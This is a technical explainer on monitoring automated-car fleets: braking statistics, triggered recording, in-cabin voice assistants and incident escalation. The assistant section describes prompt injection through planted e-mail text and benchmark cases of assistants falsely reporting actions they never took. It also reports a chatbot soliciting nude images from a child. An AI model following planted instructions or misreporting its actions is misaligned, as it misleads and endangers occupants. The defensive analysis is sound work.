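A count of braking events can show that cars are braking more often, but engineers need sensor data to find out why. Cars cannot save all of that data. The research car in Aslam and colleagues' project produces about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so a fleet of such cars would produce about 33 petabytes over a total of a million kilometres.

With triggered recording, the car keeps recent sensor data in temporary memory, overwriting the oldest. When a trigger condition is met, it saves the data from a short period, such as the 15 seconds before and the 5 seconds after. The seconds before the trigger matter most because they contain whatever the software misread. A 20-second recording from the research car at 50 km/h would take up about 9 gigabytes. Production cars usually have fewer sensors and would save less, but they may still have to wait for Wi-Fi to upload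 a recording.

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, distinguish several kinds of trigger. Rule-based triggers apply a condition to a signal, such as a deceleration above 4 m/s². Semantic triggers detect a recognisable situation, such as a pedestrian near a parked bus. Error-based triggers, which include shadow comparison, respond to a difference between expected and observed behaviour. Others detect scenes that are rare in the existing data.

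The carmaker's engineers choose the triggers, but they may have different goals. Those who train models want varied scenes. Reis and colleagues propose that the car save a scene only if it fills a gap in the existing dataset. Such a system could discard the thirtieth recording of a bridge shadow as a duplicate, although safety engineers need to count all thirty. A carmaker can meet both needs by counting every event and saving full recordings of only some.

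The triggers for recording also limit which failures the carmaker can discover. A car that records only when its sensors disagree will never save a case in which they agree but are wrong. Saving a small random sample of ordinary driving helps to reveal such cases, though the sample will contain few rare ones. The sample will also include footage of people when nothing has gone wrong, so the carmaker has to justify collecting it under privacy law.

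Robotaxi companies have an advantage in detecting software failures because they own their cars. Motional uploads all trip data after each mission. Its cars also have a dedicated recorder for collisions, minimal-risk manoeuvres and disengagements of the automated system. The ordinary crash recorder in the airbag unit does not capture data specific to automated driving, so it cannot show on its own what the software perceived.

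### A worked example: more braking after an update

Suppose a carmaker's software brakes hard without explanation twice per 100,000 km. After an update, the fleet drives 1 million km and the carmaker counts 32 of these events, when it expected 20.

1. If the true rate has not changed and the events are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20. The probability of exactly k events is e⁻²⁰ × 20ᵏ / k!.
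2. Adding the probabilities for 32 events and above gives about 0.008. An increase at least this large would occur by chance about once in 120 such periods.
3. If the carmaker tests 100 indicators every week at this level, chance alone will produce an average of 100 × 0.008 = 0.8 false alarms a week, or nearly one.

The carmaker could reduce the false alarms from all 100 indicators to about one a year by waiting for 38 events instead of 32. But if the update really had raised the rate to 3.2 per 100,000 km, the fleet would reach 38 events in the first million kilometres only about one time in six. With 4 million km of data and an equally strict test, the carmaker would detect the increase about nine times in ten, but its customers would have experienced around 128 unexplained stops by then.

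Real events are not fully independent either. If they always came in pairs, because commuters passed under the same bridge twice a day, the carmaker would have expected 10 pairs and seen 16. The probability of seeing at least 16 pairs by chance is about 0.05, compared with 0.008 if the events were independent, so the increase would be much less convincing.

The season may also have changed since the carmaker measured the old rate, and low winter sun casts longer shadows. Comparing the updated cars with cars still running the old software avoids this problem, as long as both groups drive on similar roads. Suppose the old software produced 20 events over the same distance in the same weeks. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that at least 32 of the 52 events would come from the updated cars is about 0.06. This evidence is weaker than in the first calculation because the old software's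 rate is now uncertain too.

Thirty-two events therefore justify opening a case, but they don't prove that the update is at fault. The recordings may settle the question faster than more statistics. If 15 of them show the same kind of bridge, and earlier recordings show hardly any, the engineers can start by examining how the updated software handles those bridges.

### Why rare harm is different

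This method works only if there are events to count. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of r per kilometre, the probability of none in n kilometres is e⁻ʳⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. Driving n kilometres without a fatal crash therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that a fleet's rate is below about 3/n.

After 1 million km without a death, the true rate could still be as high as three per million km, which is dangerously high. To support a claim of less than one death per 100 million km, a fleet must drive 300 million km without a death. A hundred test cars driving 200 km a day each would need about 41 years to cover that distance. A million customers' cars using the system for 10 km a day each would need 30 days, so monitoring after sale can provide evidence that a test programme could not practically gather.

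However, the count of kilometres applies to only one version of the software. If an update changes how the car perceives or reacts, the maker cannot simply add the old kilometres to the new ones. A company that releases a major update every two months may never record enough kilometres with one version to test a claim about very rare crashes.

Carmakers therefore rely on events that are more frequent than deaths, such as near misses, and assume that fewer of them mean fewer deaths. That assumption can fail, because an update that makes a car brake earlier for other vehicles could halve near misses without making the car better at detecting pedestrians in dark clothing.

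### Errors that no monitor flags

Suppose the software places a cyclist half a metre too far to the right, so the car passes much too close. The scene is familiar and the model's confidence is high. Camera and lidar agree because the same calibration error affects both. The estimated position is physically possible, and the car is within its intended conditions. The car does not brake, nobody is hurt, and only the cyclist, not the driver, notices that something went wrong. The car's records show an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

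More sensitive monitors would not solve this. Every version of the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested would have raised false alarms on more than 90% of the scans with no missed object if set to catch 99% of the scans with one. A different kind of sensor may help, but every sensor has its own weaknesses. The carmaker therefore needs evidence from people who saw what happened.

Owners can report behaviour that frightened them, including cases where the car neither braked nor handed back control. Police reports may include witness statements and traffic offences that did not lead to a crash. Insurers receive claims for minor damage that no airbag sensor registered, and can compare claim rates between models. Regulators see complaints about several makers, so they may notice a fault in a camera or software package that many of those makers buy.

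All of these sources have gaps. Cyclists and pedestrians may not know which company to contact, and an insurer often does not know whether the driving software was on. Reports can take weeks to arrive. By then, a privately owned car will usually have overwritten the relevant data, because nothing triggered a recording. A robotaxi company that keeps its trip data long enough can look up the time and place and replay the scene. For private cars, a single report may be impossible to check, but several similar ones can justify adding a trigger to record the next case.

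### Who receives the signals

No carmaker appears to have published evidence that it sends these signals to its VSOC. The BMW framework assigns a dedicated team to analyse minimal-risk manoeuvres, and its account of field monitoring does not mention a security centre. Motional's fleet-operations staff use a system called Command Center, which displays faults and vehicle health. The company describes a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, which draws on sources such as outside researchers, penetration tests and law enforcement. At management level, one board oversees both safety and cybersecurity, but the company describes no shared stream of alerts.

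The research car of Aslam and colleagues has a more direct link, alerting a remote control centre when it cannot resolve a problem itself. An operator there can view the sensor data and order an emergency stop, but the operator's job is to keep the car safe, not to look for attackers.

Standards also tend to separate the two tasks. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification on the safety of automated driving, treats field monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring as separate parts, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). The paper combines them in a single "operational monitoring" process to organise a safety argument, but it does not describe an existing centre that works this way.

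## Monitoring voice assistants and other AI in the cabin

Most signs of failing driving software appear in how the car moves or what its sensors detect on the road. A voice assistant can give a dangerous answer while the car drives normally, so carmakers need other records to find its mistakes. They also need such records for driver-monitoring cameras, because the most serious error these cameras make, missing a sleeping driver, produces no warning.

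### From a spoken request to a vehicle function

Older assistants matched speech to preset phrases, while newer ones let people speak freely. BMW Group's *Milestone in in-car speech interaction thanks to AI integration* (2026) describes this for the iX3, whose assistant uses Amazon's Alexa+. Some assistants combine several companies' services. The one in the Mercedes CLA uses ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Bing search and a Google navigation agent, according to a review by InsideEVs.

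A BMW study by Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues gives an example of a demanding request. The user wants to drive to a Mr Bergheim, who has e-mailed his address, and to stop at a fast charger if the battery falls below 10%. An assistant would typically handle this in four steps:

1. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. A language model receives the text, the carmaker's instructions and a list of functions it can call, such as searching e-mails or setting a route.
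3. The model writes a function call. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which may then call further functions.
4. When the model needs no more calls, it writes a reply, and the car reads it aloud.

The language model opens a window or sets a route by writing a request that other software executes. The carmaker can check and record every action at that point, however the user phrased the command.

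### Unwanted commands

On 25 February 2026, a car from the Geely brand Lynk & Co hit a motorway guardrail in China after its voice system switched off the headlights, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). Someone in the car had asked the system to turn off the reading lights. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) reports that attempts to switch the headlights back on failed. The next day the company apologised and sent out an update that lets people turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. Ismail (2026) notes in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that the incident is unusually well documented, with dashcam footage and a company executive's confirmation.

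Owners of other cars then tried similar commands. Zeekr models obeyed "turn off all lights" while moving, but Tesla and Xiaomi required the driver to park first, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Ismail adds that some models blocked specific commands about headlights but accepted vague ones about all the lights. Those cars probably checked the words of the command rather than the action it triggered. Checking the function call would have worked for any wording.

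Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested whether language models can make this decision themselves. They gave five models 202 written scenarios, each with a command, a speaker, the state of the vehicle and the available functions. The model had to choose one of seven responses, such as carrying out the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation or leaving it to the driver's manual controls. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the researchers' answer most often, in 89.1% of scenarios. In 161 scenarios, the right response was something other than carrying out the command immediately. GPT-4o and a Gemini Flash model wrongly chose to carry it out in two of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in three.

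Even a low error rate matters in a large fleet. Suppose a million cars each receive ten commands a day, and the assistant should not immediately carry out one in every 1,000 of those commands. A model that wrongly approves 1.2% of these would make about 120 errors a day, most of which would be harmless, though some might involve headlights.

Afroze and colleagues assumed that the model receives an accurate transcript. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands to a research prototype that converts speech into driving manoeuvres. Production cabin assistants generally do not do this. When the speech software returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a lane change to the left. An older model,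 GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused a request to stop the car. A rule that blocks any action when the transcript is empty would have prevented the first error but not the second.

### False and harmful answers

An assistant's answer can be dangerous if it omits a safety warning. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest between programs that write questions for assistants that answer from the owner's manual. The programs tried to get an assistant to leave out a relevant warning, such as that bad weather can affect adaptive cruise control. On an industrial system from BMW, 15% to 45% of a program's questions succeeded, depending on the program, the manual and the language model. On an open-source assistant, 27% to 88% did. Ordinary drivers would presumably see fewer failures, since the programs were searching for them. Another language model judged the answers,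 and it also made mistakes.

Assistants also report actions they have not taken. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested 12 models on 254 tasks in a simulated car with 58 functions and 19 rules. In one example, the function that opens the sunshade had been removed, but the assistant opened the sunroof anyway and told the user that the sunshade was open too. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on all three attempts at 80% of ordinary tasks, but at only 48% of the tasks it could not complete, where success meant admitting this. A carmaker can detect this kind of false claim fairly easily, because the record contains no matching function call. To detect a missing safety warning, the carmaker has to compare the assistant's answer with the manual.

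Some harmful conversations involve no vehicle function. In October 2025, Farah Nasser, a former journalist in Toronto, told CBC News that the Grok chatbot in her Tesla had asked her 12-year-old son for nude pictures during a conversation about football. The adult content setting and the children's mode were both off, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk's Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025). A log of vehicle commands would not record this exchange, and a VSOC that looked only for intrusions would have no reason to open a case.

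### Leaks and hidden instructions

An assistant with access to messages and calendars may read them aloud to the wrong person, such as a passenger or the next driver of a shared car. XPENG reduces a related risk by hiding notifications from other companies' apps on the central screen when several people are in the car. The data at risk can include route history, voice recordings and heart rate, according to VicOne's *AI Smart Cockpits*.

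Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. The language model receives this content as text, just like the user's request, and may follow the instructions. In the Bergheim example, the assistant has to read an e-mail that someone else wrote. VicOne warns that an attacker can make the planted text invisible to people but still readable by the model. Its examples for cars are hypothetical.

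An attacker's planted instruction and an ordinary error can produce the same function call. If the car sets off for the wrong address, the assistant may have misheard a name, picked the wrong contact or followed instructions in an attacker's e-mail. To tell these apart, the carmaker has to record which outside content the model had processed before it made the call. Both security analysts and the engineers who improve the assistant would need that record.

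### Checks before the car acts

The most dependable protection against unwanted commands is probably a permission check in ordinary software between the language model and the vehicle. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) calls this a "safety gate". When the model sends a command to switch off the headlights, the software checks the car's speed and whether it is dark, and can refuse the command or ask for confirmation. Afroze and colleagues tested language models and also concluded that carmakers need such a separate layer even with the best ones.

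The software should check the car's state when it executes the command, not when the user speaks. In tests by Feakins and colleagues, one model took up to 103 seconds to answer. A driver who was parked when asking for the tailgate to open could be on a main road by then.

Carmakers can turn more complicated rules into code too. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, 2026) built a guard that does this automatically. Under one rule in their example, an assistant that switches on the air conditioning must also close any window more than 20% open. If the driver's window is 25% open and the assistant proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the guard returns the proposal with the missing command to close the window. Other checks reject invalid commands and claims about actions that never happened. A second language model reviews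 the less certain findings, but it cannot overrule the coded rules.

In a CAR-bench competition with 30 tasks, the guarded assistant succeeded on all three attempts at 16 tasks, compared with 15 for the organisers' reference version. It solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 20. But it took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2, and used more than four times as much text. Drivers are unlikely to accept a 19-second wait to open or close a window. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes a faster design that puts the rules in the code of the functions themselves, so checking them requires no extra calls to a language model.

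Rules of this kind don't fully protect against prompt injection. For example, the guard checks that any destination code the assistant uses came from an earlier search result. This stops the model from inventing a destination, but not from using one that an attacker planted in a search result. Before acting on outside content, the assistant could read out the destination or recipient and ask the user to confirm it.

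Text filters catch some of what permission checks miss. An input filter checks for planted instructions or forbidden requests before the text reaches the model. An output filter checks for sexual content, private data or dangerous advice before the car reads out the reply. Filters can miss unusual wording or block legitimate requests. For instance, a child who reports abuse to the assistant may use words that an output filter would remove from the reply.

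### Checks after the conversation

A second language model can judge whether an answer is correct, but it is often too slow to finish before the driver hears the answer. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from CarExpert, an in-car question-answering system, with the vehicle's manual. The best method agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time and took 4.5 seconds on average. *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (2025) tested 13 models as judges of recommendations, and the time per judgement ranged from about 1 to 50 seconds.

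These judges are more practical for checking stored conversations. The one in the DeepTest competition cost 20 US cents per 1,000 requests. At that price, judging five answers a day from each of a million cars would cost about 1,000 dollars a day. False alarms are the bigger problem, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of good answers would produce about 50,000 false alerts a day. A carmaker could instead track the share of flagged answers for each topic and ask people to review a small sample.

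The record of each function call should include the function, its arguments, the state of the car, the result and whether a check blocked the call. Patterns in these records can reveal mistakes without anyone reading the conversation. For example, if people often reverse a command within a few seconds, the assistant has probably misunderstood them. Owners told Gasgoo that they had known about the headlight fault long before the crash. A weekly count of cars whose headlights were switched off by voice while moving at night might have alerted the company too.

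Each record also needs the version of the language model and of the carmaker's instructions, because a newer model can be worse at some tasks. In the CAR-bench results, GPT-5.2 succeeded on all three attempts at 42% of ambiguous requests, compared with 36% for GPT-5, but at 61% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66% for GPT-5. Each difference amounts to only a few tasks, so it may be partly chance. A carmaker with millions of conversations could measure such a change precisely if it knew which version had handled each one.

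Sudden increases in delay or cost are also useful warnings. They may mean that an assistant is calling the same function repeatedly, or that someone is using stolen credentials to run their own requests at the carmaker's expense. Averages can hide the worst delays, so the carmaker should also track the slowest 1% of replies. If delays rise in only one country, the mobile network is a more likely cause than the model.

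### In the car, in the cloud and without a connection

The table shows a sensible division of the checks for an assistant whose main model runs on a server.

| Check | Where it runs | What it can catch | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits by driving state | Car | Headlights switched off while moving | Still works |
| Input and output filters | Server, next to the main model | Planted instructions, private data, harmful replies | Works only if the car has its own filters |
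| Second model as judge | Server, after the conversation | False answers, missing warnings | Has to wait until the car uploads the text |
| Record of function calls | Car, with a copy on the server | Commands that people quickly reverse, claims without a matching action | Car stores the records and sends them later |
| Model version, delay and cost | Wherever the model runs | Faults after a change, repeated calls, stolen credentials | Car records the version and delay of its own model |

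Security is another reason for the car itself to enforce permission limits. If an intruder took over the assistant's server, the car could still reject a dangerous command.

The small language models that some cars use offline may need tighter limits. The two smallest models that Afroze and colleagues tested ran on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory and did much worse than the cloud models. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly approved 22 of the 161 commands. Llama 3.2 3B wrongly approved only six, but it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out and failed to recognise 8 of the 16 emergencies. Both are general-purpose models from 2024, and a newer one trained for cars would probably do better. Still, a carmaker could reasonably give the offline model fewer functions and route emergency calls through a physical button or fixed phrases that work without a language model.

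### Cameras that watch the driver

A driver-monitoring system can miss a tired or distracted driver, or warn one who is alert. Low sun, dark glasses or a hand can hide the eyes from the camera. The software may also mistake naturally narrow eyes for closing ones, or a glance at a mirror for distraction. Drivers who get many false warnings may cover the camera or stop taking the warnings seriously.

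The carmaker can count warnings, periods when the camera finds no face, and how often drivers switch the system off where the law allows it. It should compare individual cars as well as track the fleet average. Suppose 98% of drivers receive 0.2 false warnings an hour and the other 2% receive five. The average is about 0.3, which looks harmless, but the system is almost unusable for the 2%.

Missed cases are harder to find because the camera data show an attentive driver. The carmaker has to look for contradictions, such as a car that drifts out of its lane with no steering input for several seconds while the camera data show the driver's eyes on the road. This doesn't prove the camera was wrong, because the driver may have been looking at the road without paying attention. But if such cases are concentrated at sunrise and sunset, low sun is a plausible cause of camera errors, and engineers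 can test this with volunteers.

### What privacy limits do to the evidence

Much of what an investigator would want to see or hear is private. XPENG describes several limits on the data it collects. Each protects people in or near the car, but most also remove some evidence.

- XPENG's assistant records audio only after the wake word. An investigator can hear the command that followed but not what was said before it. If the assistant wakes by mistake, the recording may not show why. In a case like the headlight crash, this limit would matter little, because the recording would include the command.
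- Facial data for logging in stay in the car in encrypted form. A breach of the company's servers would therefore not expose them, but an investigator who suspects that the car recognised the wrong person needs access to the car itself. This promise concerns login, and XPENG does not say there how it handles images from driver monitoring.
- Because the car obscures faces and number plates in outside footage before uploading it, engineers can see a pedestrian but perhaps not which way the person was looking. If they run the driving model again on the altered images, it may not repeat its original mistake.
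- Owners can choose to contribute voice data, which XPENG uses only to improve its models. Using those recordings to investigate a complaint would break that promise. Volunteers may also differ from other owners in accent or age, so the recordings could miss faults that affect particular groups.

Collecting everything would create a privacy risk. The 2024 Volkswagen leak exposed car locations and owners' contact details. If a carmaker stored full conversations, a similar leak could also expose private messages, health questions and arguments between passengers.

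A reasonable compromise is for the car to send the carmaker a short record of every vehicle command, without speech or names, and keep the full transcript encrypted on board for a few days. After a crash or complaint, the owner could agree to release the transcript. The carmaker could have found the headlight fault from the short records alone, but not a sexual remark to a child, so the assistant's server would also need to count the replies that its filters block. Nobody could use that count to check whether the filters were right or to find harmful replies they missed, so the carmaker would still depend on parents to report those replies.

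## How an alert is judged and escalated

When an alert reaches the carmaker, someone has to decide whether it matters, who should investigate and whether to act before anyone knows the cause. The braking alert is a good test because an attack, a sensor fault or a bad update could explain it. The carmaker counted 32 unexplained hard stops in the first 1 million km after an update, compared with the 20 it expected. Suppose it is releasing the update in stages. So far 10,000 of the model's 200,000 cars have it, and another 20,000 receive it each day, so the release will finish in about ten days. Each car drives 35 km a day.

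### Who may decide what

In the process VicOne describes, the VSOC checks whether an alert about a suspected attack is real and passes it to the PSIRT, which looks for the root cause with the company's engineers and suppliers. They develop and test a fix, the company sends it to the cars, and the VSOC watches for a recurrence. *Automotive Cybersecurity Incident Response (CSIR) Framework and Its Integration into OEM Processes* (Chaudhary, Desai and Chatterjee, 2026) proposes a framework that adds standard severity classes and fixed channels for communicating with regulators and national computer emergency response teams.

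The braking alert also needs to go to the field-safety engineers, because the fault may lie in the driving software. The table shows one way a carmaker could divide authority on both escalation paths. Junior staff can take steps that are easy to reverse, but someone senior must decide on steps that affect many owners.

| Step | Who | May decide alone | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | First-tier analyst | Merge duplicates; close an alert that a record explains, such as a workshop visit | Anything unexplained about how a car moved |
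| Enrichment | Second-tier analyst or shared incident desk | Save data from the cars; ask for more detail | Any change to how a car behaves |
| Severity rating | Duty lead | Raise the rating; pause an update that is still going out | Lowering the rating, which needs agreement from the other team |
| Investigation | PSIRT, field-safety engineers, or both if the cause is unclear | Call in suppliers; recommend a remedy | Switching off a function; a recall |
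| Decision | Safety board, or an executive on call | Restrict a function, stop sales or start a recall | Nothing |
| Notice | Regulatory and customer-service staff | Wording, within the legal limits | Any doubt about whether the company must report |

The limit on the first-tier analyst matters most for AI failures, which someone looking for intruders might otherwise close as "not security".

During enrichment, staff add information that the car did not send. Häckel and colleagues expected that experts would sometimes have to read logs by hand to evaluate an incident. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), a voluntary guide, recommends a database of every car's hardware, software and update history. Without one, an analyst may not know which software version a car was running when it braked.

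NHTSA also suggests that companies appoint a senior officer who is directly accountable for product cybersecurity. That would not be enough for the braking alert, because such an officer may have no authority over the driving software. Whoever decides needs authority over both cybersecurity and the driving software, and needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

A company often has to notify the authorities before it has diagnosed the cause of a crash, because some legal deadlines start when it learns of the crash. The first report may have to say that the cause is still unclear, but it should include everything important that the company knows. The robotaxi company Cruise was penalised for omitting such information after a crash in 2023.

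### Rating the severity

Judging an alert can start with the scheme from EVITA, a European research project on the security of in-car networks. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues rate the harm from an attack from 0 to 4 in each of four areas: safety, privacy, money and vehicle operation. The safety class depends on how badly people could be hurt and whether the attack affects more than one vehicle. A separate controllability rating, from 1 to 4, describes how far the driver can still prevent an accident. SAE's *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* includes the EVITA severity classes. In *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) discuss how carmakers can use such methods to comply with ISO/SAE 21434.

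One of EVITA's worked examples is unauthorised braking. It gets 2 for safety and 2 for controllability. A controllability rating of 2 means avoiding an accident is difficult but usually possible with a sensible response. EVITA then combines these ratings with the probability that an attack would succeed. The safety risk is 4 for faking a brake warning from a nearby car, which is fairly easy, and 1 for corrupting the software of the car's sensors, which is very hard.

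That last step helps engineers choose which attacks to prevent when they design a car, but it is much less useful once cars are braking on the road. The driver behind is in the same danger whatever the cause, and if the model is at fault, there is no attacker whose chances of success anyone could estimate. EVITA also puts incidents affecting several vehicles in the same category as those affecting 200,000, separating out only those that affect a single vehicle, and does not account for how quickly the number grows.

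The scheme below therefore keeps EVITA's classes for injury and controllability but replaces attack probability with exposure. Exposure is the number of cars that will have the problem within a week if nobody intervenes, so it reflects both how many cars have the problem now and how fast it is spreading.

| Points | Possible injury (EVITA) | Controllability (EVITA) | Cars exposed within a week (added) |
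|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A normal response usually avoids an accident | Fewer than 100 |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Difficult, but a sensible response usually avoids one | 100 to 10,000 |
| 2 | Severe, or light to moderate in several vehicles | Very difficult, even for an experienced driver | More than 10,000 |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal, or severe in several vehicles | The driver cannot influence the outcome | – |
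| 4 | Life-threatening or fatal in several vehicles | – | – |

The total runs from 0 to 9. A carmaker might put cases with 0 to 2 points in the ordinary queue, investigate those with 3 or 4 within a few days, require a decision the same day for 5 or 6, and call an executive at any hour for 7 or more. These limits are illustrative. If nobody could be hurt, EVITA's other three areas should set the priority instead.

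The braking alert gets 2 points for injury because a rear-end collision can hurt people in two vehicles. It gets 1 point for controllability, and 2 more because 150,000 cars will have the update in a week at the current pace. The total of 5 requires a decision the same day. If the duty lead pauses the update at 10,000 cars, the total falls to 4.

A fixed sum can underrate a single case. If an intruder controls the brakes of one car, the alert would score only 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, although the driver needs help immediately, so the duty lead must be free to raise any rating.

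Other schemes are better for software flaws that have not yet caused an incident. *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, considers whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, how it affects safety and how common the product is. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* also considers how exposed the system is and how useful the flaw would be to an attacker. *Considerations for Vulnerability Management in the Automotive Industry* compares SSVC with other methods, including one that estimates the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. These schemes are hard to apply when a car's AI misreads a shadow, because there is no exploit to assess.

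### Finding the cause of the braking

The table lists evidence that could separate the three explanations. None of it is conclusive alone.

| Evidence | Attack | Sensor fault | Model made worse by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Either version, or all cars with one vulnerable part | Either version | Mostly the updated cars |
| Place | Often near one transmitter or altered sign | The same few cars in many places | Many cars in similar places |
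| Weather and light | Usually no pattern | Perhaps rain, frost or heat | Conditions that change the camera image, such as low sun |
| Signed-file checks | May show an altered or unapproved file | Normally pass | Pass |
| Network events | Perhaps unexpected messages, logins or diagnostic sessions | Perhaps fault codes or frozen sensor values | None |
| Replay of recordings | Both versions brake if the recording contains forged input | Both versions brake | The new version brakes and the old one does not |

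NHTSA's guide advises carmakers to consider attacks that deceive the sensors from outside the car, which may leave no network event. These attacks include altering road signs, blinding cameras and tricking machine-learning software into detecting things that are not there.

Suppose the investigation goes as follows:

1. The 32 events come from 30 cars, and no car has more than two. A few damaged sensors therefore cannot explain the increase.
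2. All 30 cars pass the signed-file checks. One logged a failed attempt to unlock an ECU, but service records show that it was in a workshop at the time.
3. Recordings of 28 events have arrived. Fifteen show a bridge in low sun, and the bridges are in nine different towns. An attacker would have had great difficulty arranging that.
4. Engineers play the 15 bridge recordings through both versions of the software. The new version brakes in 14 of them and the old one in two.

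The replay result is not decisive because the cars made those recordings only when the new version braked. They leave out any scene in which only the old version would have braked. The engineers should also replay, with the new version, the 20 recordings from cars that still have the old software and drove the same distance. If the new version brakes in 17 of those, the update has removed few of the old errors and added a new kind.

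A worse model is now by far the best explanation. Security staff should still check the logs of the development systems before they rule out an attack, because the signed-file checks would not reveal tampering that happened before the release.

### When each team has half the evidence

In the investigation above, one group can see everything. Suppose instead that the VSOC has the file checks, network events and workshop records, while the field-safety engineers have the recordings and driving data. On Monday the VSOC finds no sign of an attack and closes its case. On Tuesday the engineers notice the bridges, but they cannot confirm that the 30 cars were running the approved software. They ask the VSOC, but their request is filed under the closed case, which nobody is reading. When an analyst eventually replies, the privacy office has to approve matching the two sets of records, because the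 VSOC lists cars under pseudonyms and the engineers use chassis numbers.

If this takes three days and the update continues, the updated cars will drive about 5.25 million km in that time. At 3.2 hard stops per 100,000 km instead of 2, they will make about 63 extra stops. If the duty lead pauses the update at 10,000 cars, they will make about 13 extra stops.

The teams can avoid this by agreeing in advance on questions that each will answer for the other within an hour, such as "Do these 30 cars pass the file checks?" The VSOC can answer that without handing over its logs, and the engineers can say what the recordings show without sharing the footage. The teams also need a common way of identifying cars.

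### The handover to the PSIRT

A well-known weak point is the handoff from the VSOC, which notices an attack, to the PSIRT and engineers, who can fix the product. According to VicOne, the VSOC struggles to judge how many vehicles a threat could affect. The PSIRT then has to work out which components and suppliers are involved, and whether the supplier's contract still covers security support. Finding the right contacts can be difficult, and details get muddled as questions go back and forth.

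In *Künstliche Intelligenz im Vehicle Security Operation Center*, a white paper from the consultancy P3, Trompler and Sitar (2025) also blame disconnected tools, manual handovers and a shortage of analysts who know vehicles. They explain that companies usually organise incident response separately from monitoring, which makes a handover necessary.

VicOne says that a carmaker will treat a flaw in a supplier's module as a quality or warranty matter and probably demand a fix by a deadline. A supplier that expects to pay for the repair may be reluctant to share evidence that its module is at fault. Trompler and Sitar recommend contracts that specify what data the supplier will provide and how it will report flaws and respond to incidents.

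VicOne's main remedy is for the VSOC to check a case thoroughly, then send the PSIRT a ticket with the evidence and a recommended action. The ticket goes to a shared platform that records which components each product contains. VicOne and its partner Block Harbor sell software for this, but a carmaker could do it with its own tools. For the braking alert, a good ticket would give the number of cars checked and the number affected, the software versions, the explanations staff have already ruled out, the date when the cars will overwrite their data, and the name of the person who has to reply.

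*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes something similar for warnings that cars send each other. If a car cannot judge a message, it passes the message to a higher tier with an anomaly score and the evidence from its own sensors. The higher tier accepts the message if several other vehicles confirm it. Otherwise it drops the message and alerts the whole zone. Passing on the evidence is sensible, but the rule for dropping messages is risky because on an empty road no other vehicle can confirm a genuine warning. A PSIRT could make the same mistake by rejecting a ticket because it has no reports of the problem in other models, when nobody has checked those models.

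VicOne also offers "virtual patches", rules in the car that block a known attack until a proper fix is ready. It advertises an average of 102 days of protection from them. Such a rule could not stop a car from braking for a shadow, because there is no attack to block.

NHTSA recommends that companies measure how well their response process works. For this handover, a useful measure would be the time between the VSOC sending a case and a named person in the PSIRT accepting it. The VSOC should remain responsible for the case until someone accepts it.

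### Warning other carmakers

If the cause lies in a part that several carmakers buy, the others need a warning too. The industry shares threat reports through the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), which 14 carmakers founded in 2015. Members can share information anonymously through a private portal, read threat reports and take part in exercises, according to Auto-ISAC (2024). Security vendors, researchers and government agencies cannot become members but can join partner and community programmes. Auto-ISAC (2025) counts 80 member companies and says they represent over 99% of light vehicles on North American roads, though this does not measure how much they report.

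NHTSA encourages all companies, including those that are not members of Auto-ISAC, to report all incidents and vulnerabilities to Auto-ISAC as soon as possible, and to report incidents to CISA. NHTSA is not a member of Auto-ISAC and cannot see what members share, so a report to Auto-ISAC does not replace one to NHTSA. In a speech to the group, NHTSA asked companies to share information with the agency as well.

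Sharing also carries legal and commercial risks, so a company may well decide to wait. Michael King, a lawyer at the supplier Continental who chaired Auto-ISAC's legal working group, describes the aim as helping members weigh the risks against the rewards.

Shulman's *Auto-ISAC Keynote*, a speech by NHTSA's deputy administrator in October 2024, reports that NHTSA had closely assessed more than 75 vehicle cybersecurity cases in about ten years and that two had led to safety recalls. The first was the Jeep recall of 2015. The second, in September 2024, covered 140,000 data-recording devices in heavy vehicles, which an intruder could have reprogrammed to send false messages to the vehicle. Outside researchers reported both flaws, so neither case shows how well carmakers warn each other.

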